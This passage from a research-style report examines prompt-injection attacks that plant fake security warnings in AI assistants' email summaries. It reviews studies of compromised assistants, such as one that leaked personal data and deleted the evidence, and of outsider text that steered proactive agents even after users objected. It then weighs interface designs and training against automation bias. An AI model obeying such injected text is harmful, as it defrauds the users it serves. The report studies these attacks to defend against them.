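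People have already lost money by trusting contact details from an AI. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records that Google's AI-written search summaries repeatedly gave scammers' telephone numbers as customer support lines. Android Authority describes the case of Alex Rivlin, who wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise. He rang the number in the summary and gave his card details to the scammer who answered. Rivlin rang the number because an AI supplied it, although the case didn't involve a planted warning.

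### Why careful people may fall for it

Marta has probably learned to be suspicious of emails that ask her to call about her password. A warning in a summary doesn't look like one of those emails. She asked for the summary, it appears in the assistant's usual layout, and the rest of it is accurate. Permiso argues that people have been trained to distrust emails but not the panel where Copilot's summaries appear.

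If she opens the original email, she will find an ordinary message with no warning in it. This should make her suspicious, but because the warning is about her account and not the email, she may conclude that the assistant noticed the problem by itself. The most obvious check then wouldn't refute the warning and might even make it seem more official.

The attacker also tells her in the warning to hurry, which may make her check less thoroughly, as it did the pilots. A real break-in can justify some haste, but she could usually spend a few minutes opening her account's own security page with little added risk, and doing so could defeat the attack.

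Calling the support line also looks protective. Marta would refuse to give her password to a stranger, but here she would be calling to keep it safe. Someone who worries a lot about security has more reason to call than someone who doesn't. Careful people often ask whether an action is risky, and this one seems cautious.

### Who notices a compromised assistant?

*Are You Sure?*, published in February 2026, tested how often people notice that an attacker has manipulated their assistant. The researchers built a platform called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI often. Each person used an assistant for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing fares. The researchers had compromised the assistant in every task. For example, the travel assistant added $10 to a competitor's price, and the email assistant sent personal information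 to an attacker and then deleted the evidence.

In one task that came close to a planted warning, participants asked an assistant to write a medical report from a patient's depression questionnaire. Hidden text in the questionnaire made the assistant report a dangerously high risk for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. Participants later rated this the most serious of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, but they noticed it only 7.3% of the time.

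Each participant saw a disclaimer once at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert when the assistant produced something suspicious. Those who got the alert had to acknowledge it before they could continue. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, counting "unsure" as a yes, and asked them to describe it.

| | Static disclaimer | Interrupting alert |
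|---|---|---|
| Noticed something, all tasks | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Identified the attack, all tasks | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Noticed something, web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Noticed something, cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Noticed something, travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Noticed something, email | 9.3% | 15% |

With the reminder, people noticed something 20% of the time. Even with an alert that stopped their work, they reported something unusual only 25% of the time.

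The paper describes balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits only the sizes in the results. If those are the real sizes, the researchers didn't assign people as evenly as they describe, and the differences between groups may partly reflect who was in them. The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks rather than of people, because 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed at least one attack.

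The alert helped most when people could easily check the assistant's work. An odd spelling in a cover letter is visible at a glance, but an inflated fare is hard to spot without looking up the price elsewhere. The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. That is plausible, but if the alert group had 60 people, only about 20 did each task, and the 15% in the travel and email tasks is about three people in each.

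Neither technical skill nor confidence appeared to protect people. With the disclaimer, technical professionals noticed something wrong 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for other participants. With the alert, the figures were 22.2% and 26.5%. When an assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals who had seen only the disclaimer noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that experts examine the quality of the assistant's work and assume that the process behind it is sound. People who were confident that they could spot problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, compared with 8.9% for less confident people.

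People who missed the attacks despite seeing the reminder or the alert often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more than before. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety." They apparently took the notices as a sign that the system was well protected. Marta might likewise assume that a product with visible security checks would have caught a fake warning.

The study measured only whether people noticed an attack, not whether they refused to go along with it. Some attacks, such as the leak of personal information, didn't require the user to obey anything. The study also had no tasks with an honest assistant, so it can't show how often people would have called normal output unusual. The rise from 8.6% to 25% could therefore mean that the alert made people more suspicious of everything. The rise in correct identifications is better evidence that the alert helped,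 since people would need more than general suspicion to describe the attack. Over 90% of people who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, but the study didn't track what they did later.

### Following advice they doubted

In an October 2025 experiment, reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a laptop for an imaginary job with help from a compromised chatbot. They thought they were testing how useful it was. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or switching off the screen lock.

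Eight people followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. The paper also says that people completed 16 of the 30 tasks with harmful advice. These figures don't quite match, because eight people following two pieces each would account for all 16, leaving none for the other four.

Participants distrusted the chatbot in 17 of 28 ratings when its advice was harmful and in 8 of 42 when it was sound. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they told good advice from bad somewhat better than the physicians in Chanda's study. But several followed advice they distrusted. One participant, who had never configured a firewall before, had little confidence in the firewall instructions but carried them out anyway.

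Participants trusted harmful advice more when it looked protective. When the chatbot told them to run several antivirus programs at once or add unsafe firewall rules, they trusted the advice in 7 of 12 ratings. When it told them to use a weak password, leave the drive unencrypted or disable the screen lock, they trusted the advice in 4 of 16. This supports the worry about warnings that ask for a protective-looking action. But participants also knew less about antivirus programs and firewalls, which could explain the difference.

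Accurate directions to a setting also seemed to make some people rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, even though its advice about the setting was bad. One participant's rating rose after the chatbot correctly explained how to switch off the screen lock, although they said they wouldn't have switched it off. If a planted warning describes the menus in Marta's banking app correctly, she may take that as a reason to believe the rest.

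Participants were more likely to obey the chatbot in the experiment than they would be at home, because they couldn't search the web and the written tasks included instructions to act on its advice. Marta can check other sources, and nobody has told her to do what her assistant recommends.

### When the assistant adds the personal details

A stranger who plants a warning may know almost nothing about Marta, but her assistant knows a great deal. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit that knowledge in proactive assistants, which make suggestions without waiting for a request. The outsider controlled only some text about one product and never saw the user's information. The text instructed the assistant to favour the product, relate it to the user's circumstances and offer help with using it.

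In three test environments, the share of users who accepted the product rose by 77.4 percentage points (from 9.5% to 86.9%), 47.0 points and 33.7 points. But language models played all the users, so these figures don't predict how people would behave. The study also tested recommendations, not warnings, and the products always met the user's basic requirements.

Its results on personal details are more relevant to planted warnings. In the first environment, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user, the user accepted in 44% of cases when the instructions only favoured the product. Adding instructions to relate the product to the user's circumstances raised this to 80%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34%. The outsider could therefore write one generic text and leave the assistant to make it personal. A planted warning might reach Marta with the name of her bank and the date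 of her last payment, which she could mistake for proof that it was genuine. In Permiso's tests, instructions in an email led Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages while it was writing a summary.

Questioning the assistant may not expose the attack. In 25 longer conversations, the assistant supported the outsider's goal at some point in 92% of cases, compared with 32% without the planted instructions. It sometimes continued after the simulated user objected. Marta's assistant might respond to her doubts by finding more reasons to believe the warning.

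### Damage to genuine warnings

Planted warnings can harm people who never receive one, by making them doubt genuine warnings. Figueroa recommends teaching users that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts. Android Authority advises readers not to blindly trust messages in Gemini that ask them to click a link or make a call. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but Gemini also displays real security warnings, and Google tells people on its help page to take notice of its warnings in Gmail. To follow all of this advice, a user has to know which words on the screen came from Google and which came from an email.

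There seems to be no published experiment on how people respond to real warnings after learning about planted ones, so the size of this effect is unknown. By a rough calculation, it could do more harm than the attacks. On the earlier figures, Marta sees about 18 warnings in ten years, of which two or three are true. If she spends an hour changing her password in the bank's own app after each one, she spends about 18 hours and avoids about 48 hours of losses. If she stops believing her assistant and ignores every warning, she loses that net gain of roughly 31 hours.

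A planted warning that emptied Marta's savings would set her back 400 hours. Among many people like her, ignoring all warnings would therefore do more harm than the attacks unless more than about one person in 13 lost their savings this way every ten years. If people ignored only a random quarter of their warnings, the threshold would be about one in 52. The harm from distrust is also harder to see. Someone who ignores a true warning may never connect her loss with a news story about fake ones, whereas someone who loses her savings to a scammer will probably report it.

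These numbers are invented, and the balance would shift if attacks became common. If attackers planted one in every hundred warnings Marta saw, the chance that a given warning was true would fall only from 13.7% to 13.6%, too small a drop to justify ignoring it. She should be more suspicious of any link or phone number in the warning, since on the earlier figures even a 1% chance of an attack means using it isn't worth the risk.

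People may not adjust so precisely. In Keller and Rice's experiment, an unreliable aid led people to treat a perfect one much the same way. One participant in the chatbot study distrusted sound advice to encrypt the laptop because they would have done so only if their employer had told them to directly. Some distrust of the sound chatbot was justified, however. Five of the eight cases concerned the screen lock, and the chatbot had sometimes suggested waiting 30 minutes or more before locking.

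News of planted warnings could also change very little. Many HAT-Lab participants missed the attacks despite repeated notices about the risk, and some ended up trusting AI more. If people do become distrustful, attackers could benefit from that too, because a user who has learned to dismiss her assistant's alerts may dismiss a true one about a theft in progress.

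## Which interface designs cut harmful deference without losing useful trust?

The designers of Marta's assistant can word a warning as an order or only as a description of a problem, and they can add a confidence score, an explanation, a link or a disclaimer. A good design makes her less likely to act on false warnings but just as likely to act on true ones. If she becomes less likely to act on both, the design may only have made her more reluctant to act on any warning.

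Many studies measure only half of this. In HAT-Lab, for example, nobody tested whether the interrupting alert also made people suspect an honest assistant.

### Describing a problem or giving an order

In human factors research, a status display describes a condition, such as ice on an aircraft's tail, while a command display tells the pilot what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, nine with no aid, nine with a status display and nine with a command display. A wrong diagnosis is dangerous because ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses.

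The status and command displays both helped when they were correct. When they were wrong, stalls rose from 30% to 89%, and the command display did more harm than the status display. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays for systems that can make mistakes. But a later icing experiment didn't reproduce the difference between the displays. Students in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment were also no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the aid recommended a repair with it.

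The results may be mixed because a trained pilot already knows what to do about ice on the tail, so naming the condition is almost the same as giving the order. Marta has no practised response to a break-in, so she has to decide what to do when she is told "Someone signed in from a new device" rather than "move your savings now".

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it stands. The more of a task a system takes over, the more it helps when it works and the more harm it does when it fails. In one experiment, people steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct runs, the line led into a table. People with the autopilot did best on the correct runs but worst on the wrong one. The guidance line alone made steering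 easier than doing it by hand and did little extra harm when it was wrong.

In a recent chess experiment, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared alerts with recommendations. About 300 players from 55 countries played full games, sometimes with help from a program. At critical moments, the program either showed the best move or only told the player that the decision was critical. Showing the move improved the critical decision more than an alert did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After an alert, players also did better on later moves. For experts, the alert gave over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move, but weaker players gained less from it.

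The program's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment can't show whether a simple alert protects people from bad advice. A chess player who gets an alert can also see the whole board, while Marta probably isn't looking at her account and is a novice when it comes to bank fraud. She might do better with a message that describes the problem and suggests a safe way to check it, such as "Your bank reports a sign-in from a new device. Open the bank's app to see which devices are signed in." There seems to be no published test comparing such a message with a command.

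### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence score can help people decide which warnings to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence continually updated as they flew 28 approaches.

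The pilots who were shown the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated its accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. That would help Marta too, since someone who has followed a false warning can often limit the damage by noticing early. But fewer stalls could result from rejecting wrong advice, accepting right advice or both, so the stall count doesn't show how often pilots did each.

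*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reported a drawback of showing an aid's confidence. Forty-one students looked for targets in simulated radar images, with an aid that showed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was there. These percentages were accurate. On clear images with no target, students wrongly reported one 26% of the time when the aid showed 25% confidence and 63% of the time when it showed 75%.

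But the students also found more of the real targets at high confidence, about 81% compared with 59%, judging from how many targets they reported in total. Someone who knows that three in four images contain a target should say yes more readily, so the extra false alarms were at least partly a sensible result of using the score.

The researchers' description of the aid also influenced the students, though with less reason. Some students read that the aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete, but its confidence was equally accurate for both groups. On blurred images with no target, when the aid's confidence was 50%, students who had read that it was advanced reported a target 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. A company that calls its assistant an expert may get the same effect.

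Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested what happens when the confidence score is misleading. An AI said which colour of dots was most common in an animation, and 200 people judged whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so people could only go by the AI's confidence. Each person made 50 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct.

| Confidence shown | Believed right answers, first ten → last ten | Believed wrong answers, first ten → last ten |
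|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% → 90% | 48% → 18% |
| Too high | Not reported → 92% | 62% → 19% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 51% → 73% | 68% → 35% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI almost completely. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

Marta can't learn this way because, on the earlier figures, she would need about 28 years to receive 50 warnings. The AI's confidence in the experiment was also unusually informative. Someone who used it perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a reliable measure of uncertainty is difficult to calculate for language models.

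The score also has to measure how likely the warning is to be true. An assistant might be 99% sure that it has summarised an email correctly even when the email is fake. If "99%" appears beside the warning, Marta could easily read it as the chance of a break-in.

### Making people think first

Some designs make people stop and think before they can accept advice. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a doctor might have to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI advice: asking people for their own decision before showing the AI's, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only if they asked.

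People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may help least with people who are unlikely to think carefully on their own.

Marta can rarely make her own judgment first, but the assistant could still ask her a question before she acts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for office tasks. Three of the five drafts contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, a second had to say how the result would change if the AI changed a step, a third answered both kinds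 of question, and a fourth answered none.

People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment didn't clearly show that asking questions is better than asking none. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts.

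After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers report that people who considered assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who answered no questions. In the raw results, however, the people who considered assumptions were the most accurate. The adjusted results also show higher accuracy on the flawed drafts, while the raw results show lower accuracy. The researchers may therefore have swapped the codes for right and wrong, in which case the adjusted result would favour the questions about assumptions.

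The questions didn't make the work feel significantly harder. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though those who answered them caught fewer errors. A company that chose between the designs based on user ratings might therefore pick the worse one.

Marta's assistant could ask "What have you seen yourself that suggests a break-in?" before it helped her move any money. Answering for ten seconds after each of her 18 warnings in ten years would take her three minutes in total. If the assistant asked before every routine task, she would probably start answering without thinking.

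### Explanations that only persuade

An explanation can give people something to check, or it can just make the advice more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions after reading a language model's answer. The study varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model when it was right and when it was wrong, and the d′ calculated from those two rates.

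| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

With no explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people more confident and more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

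People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Explanations with facts that people could compare gave them a chance to catch the error, but most people still missed it.

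Other studies support the distinction between persuading people and giving them evidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but didn't make them more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's confidence barely predicted whether people switched.

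The strongest result comes from showing people the data behind the advice. Wickens describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people with air traffic control experience. An automated aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft too close to another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights graphically, which the usual radar screen doesn't do.

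The display improved performance slightly when the advice was right and greatly reduced the harm from the first wrong recommendation. It also helped people answer questions about where the aircraft were. It therefore reduced harmful deference without reducing useful trust, though a busy, experienced controller can read such a display far more easily than Marta can read a bank's security log.

### Links to the original warning

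The original message is the closest thing to raw data for a relayed warning. If the assistant linked to the bank's notice, Marta could see that the bank wrote "this may have been you". The experiment with sources gives some support for such links, but people opened at least one source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and they still accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone.

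Some participants also trusted an answer more just because it had links. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could often find the mistake. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer when the sources contradicted it. But an attacker could link to a fake page that agrees with the warning. Even genuine sources didn't protect the physicians in Chanda's study who thought the sources supported the model's wrong answer.

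When answers came without explanations, showing sources added about 11 seconds of checking if the answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong, so people spent more time checking when it was useful.

A link to the whole email may not expose a planted warning if the attacker has hidden the text. The assistant could instead link to the exact sentence that led to the warning. If Marta followed the link and found no visible sentence, she would have a reason to doubt the warning. This is only a proposal, and the software would have to find the sentence itself, because the attacker might control a link that the language model wrote.

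Labels that name a warning's source have the same problem. "From your bank" is useful if the mail program has confirmed the sender, but dangerous if the assistant is only repeating the email's claim. No published experiment seems to have tested whether source labels help people judge warnings relayed by an assistant.

### A one-step check

A button that opened the bank's app would make it easier to check a warning without relying on the assistant. On the earlier figures, about one warning in seven is true. If Marta spends ten minutes on the phone to the bank after each warning, she spends about 73 minutes for every real break-in. If the button cut each check to one minute, she would spend about seven.

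The check is independent only if the phone opens the installed app directly, without using an address from the email or the assistant's text. The page also has to show information that would differ if the warning were false. A list of devices that have signed in would be more useful than a balance, since a thief may not have taken anything yet.

Designers propose checks like this because people check more when checking takes less effort, as the capsule students did. But some of those students opened the right readings without taking them in, and Marta could do the same with the app. The page would help more if it showed a simple question, such as "Is this your phone?", next to the newest device. No one has tested whether such a button makes people less likely to act on false warnings from AI assistants, or keeps them acting on true ones.

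### Standing disclaimers

Many assistants display a notice that they can make mistakes. The same notice appears beside both true and false warnings, so Marta can't use it to tell which kind she has received. It might still help by prompting her to check, but recent studies suggest that such notices have little effect.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The third group's banner also warned that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

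The simple AI label had no measurable effect. The more specific labels lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but didn't significantly change how right people felt they were or whether they intended to make amends.

The contrast between opinions and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. With the specific labels, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than some of the changes in trust, and the data are also compatible with a drop of about 0.2. So the labels may have slightly affected both trust and this belief, but probably not enough to protect many people. Since the chatbot never gave balanced advice, the study can't show whether the labels would also have made people reject good advice.

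In a randomized trial on clinical decisions, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a common disclaimer.

Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short pieces of advice with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or one at the top. The placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5. Some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more, much as some people in HAT-Lab felt safer after seeing its notices.

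### Ranking alerts and sending fewer

A graded alert looks or sounds different depending on how serious or likely the danger is. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction information. One graded its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

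Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but the first hospital's software didn't let them continue without changing the prescription. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too. The comparison supports grading as a way to get more alerts accepted, but it doesn't show whether doctors were right to accept them, so it isn't evidence that grading helps doctors tell good alerts from bad ones.

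Grading alerts also stops being useful if too many get the highest grade, as the "very severe" alerts at UZ Leuven suggest. Marta's assistant would need to save its most urgent style for cases where she could lose a lot by waiting, and judge urgency by something an attacker can't change by writing "urgent" in an email.

Repetition can weaken people's response to a warning even when the warning stays accurate, an effect psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure it over a working week. People paid less attention to computer security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, though their attention partly recovered overnight.

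In a second experiment, people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw warnings about the data some apps wanted to use. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Varying the design protects against inattention caused by repetition, but it could also make people notice false warnings more, so the benefit depends on how many warnings are true. Frequent changes might also make it harder to recognise a fake warning.

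Sending fewer warnings would slow habituation, but someone has to decide which ones people can do without. In the Dutch intensive-care trial, there were fewer dangerous drug combinations with selective alerts, while other hospitals that cut alerts still had high override rates. If Marta's assistant sent the bank's alerts at once and put her cousin's in a weekly summary, nine in ten of the alerts that interrupted her would be true. But one in ten of her cousin's warnings is also true, and those would reach her up to a week late.

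The table below treats accepting right advice as similar to acting on a true warning, because most of the experiments tested advice.

| Design | Action on true warnings | Action on false warnings | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the problem instead of giving an order | Helps less in the moment, at least in chess | Lower in some experiments, unchanged in others | Moderate but mixed |
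| Accurate confidence for each warning | Higher once people learn to use it | Lower once people learn to use it | Moderate with repeated feedback, weak for language models |
| Asking for a judgment or posing questions first | No clear change in the 2026 study | Lower in the 2021 study, unclear in the 2026 one | Moderate for advice, untested for relayed warnings |
| Written explanation | Higher | Often higher | Fairly strong |
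| Showing the underlying data | Slightly higher | Lower | Moderate, from air traffic control |
| Links to sources | Slightly higher | Lower | One good experiment with factual questions |
| Source labels on relayed warnings | Unknown | Unknown | Only proposed |
| One-step check outside the assistant | Unknown | Unknown | Only proposed, with indirect support |
| Standing disclaimer | Rarely measured | Little or no change | Moderate |
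| Grading alerts by severity | Acceptance rises, but studies rarely separate true from false | Rarely measured | Weak to moderate, mostly from hospitals |
| Varying a warning's appearance | Declines more slowly with repetition | Not measured | Moderate for security warnings |
| Sending fewer alerts | Mixed | Fewer chances to act on one | Moderate in intensive care, mixed elsewhere |

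## Which training and instructions help people judge warnings?

A user, her employer or her bank can change how she responds to her assistant, but just telling people to check has had little effect in experiments.

### Telling people to check

Skitka's NASA report describes a second experiment with the simulated flying task, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

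The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's directives and others that they must. A third group also had to check every directive, but first heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside each directive.

Neither the second person, the order to check, nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. Explaining the errors helped with wrong directives. Students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. But the students who heard the explanation missed as many unannounced events as the others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their journal article on the experiment.

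This is likely because each directive reminds people of what they learned. When the aid is silent, nothing reminds them to look at the gauges.

Even with the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong directives. The physicians in Pakistan, who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, also did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Skitka counted only the students' errors on those 12 events, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation also made them doubt correct directives.

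A second opinion could still be useful despite the result for pairs. The co-pilots had sums to do and were watching the same screen. If Marta asked her brother about a warning, he might help more by looking at the bank's own page than by rereading the assistant's message.

### Feeling responsible

People might check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In another experiment by Skitka's group, 181 students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable. But similar demands made no significant difference to the professional pilots in the 1998 engine-fire study.

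Mosier and colleagues then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, regardless of what the researchers had asked them to do. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

That last result is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't choose which pilots would feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may feel responsible and check more, without the feeling causing the checks. Pilots who remember checking may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

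The students and pilots may have differed because pilots answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter's demand that they do so adds little. With only 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Marta already has her own savings at stake, so reminding her that she is responsible for them probably wouldn't change much.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Seeing an aid fail during practice seems to help people more than only hearing that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment with the space-capsule simulation. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that the aid might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the capsule more closely when the aid was silent. Some students still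 followed the first wrong diagnosis in the test.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 23 engineering students. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice.

| In the test | Practised with missed faults | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19 | 14 |
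| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Share of necessary readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practising with faults the aid missed made students much better at catching the first such fault, although the groups were so small that 80% was only eight people. It did not improve how they handled diagnoses. In Meyer's terms, they relied less on the aid's silence but complied with its advice as much as before. This differs from Keller and Rice's experiment, in which an unreliable aid affected how people treated a perfectly reliable one.

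The groups were nearly equal by the second missed fault. The other students had apparently learned the same lesson from experiencing one miss themselves, though the second fault may have been easier to notice. Learning this way does little harm in a simulation, but Marta might lose her savings in the process.

A person who gets fraud alerts from an AI assistant would need practice with each kind of mistake it might make. If the assistant showed her a few false alerts during setup, she might check later alerts more carefully but still never read a bank statement. To prepare her for missed thefts, it would also have to let her find a suspicious payment that it hadn't mentioned.

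### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A short warning would take less time than practice, if it worked. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and judged whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended on which colour was more common.

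A supposed AI labelled the first 60 samples. It was right about 50 of them but wrong about all ten with one mixture, such as 40% dark and 60% light. People then judged 25 more samples without the AI, to show whether they had picked up its mistake.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. The second, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general message that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased or wrong. The third repeated this test with 243 people and added a group that read the message but worked without the AI.

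The table shows how often people were wrong about the mixture the AI always got wrong. The last column covers the reverse mixture, which was about as difficult but which the AI labelled correctly.

| Experiment and message | Wrong while the AI was giving bad advice | Wrong after the AI was switched off | Wrong when the AI's advice was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
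| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 1: No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| 3: General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% | 13% (no advice) |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy. Their first experiment gives only weak support for this. Students told the AI was "20% wrong" did significantly better than those given no figure, but only in the second half of their time with the AI. They did not do significantly better than students told it was "80% correct", so both figures may have helped.

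The general warning reduced errors significantly in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. In the two experiments combined, the warning had a modest benefit. People followed the bad advice about 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it.

The researchers also argue that in the third experiment the warning protected people after the AI was switched off. They point out that unwarned people then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence.

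In the third experiment, 81% of those who saw no warning said they had noticed the AI making errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 19%, close to the true 17%. They still followed its bad advice about a third of the time, although people working alone almost never made that mistake. Like Skitka's students, they needed a reason to look at the sample in front of them more than they needed a better estimate of the aid's accuracy.

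The warnings didn't seem to make people reject correct advice. In the third experiment, the AI's correct labels cut errors on the reverse mixture from 13% to between 3% and 5%, and people kept most of that benefit when they had read the warning. But they could see the answer for themselves, and correct advice usually agreed with what they saw, so they had little reason to reject it. Marta can't tell whether a break-in is real by glancing at the message, so a warning about AI errors might make her doubt true and false alerts alike.

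Vicente and Matute mention one experiment that supports this worry, in which Gaba and colleagues told people that a fair computer model might be biased. People became less likely to trust the model.

### Phishing drills

Many employers test their staff with phishing drills. They send out a fake scam email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake. These drills are the closest thing to practice with planted warnings, and some have run for years with thousands of people.

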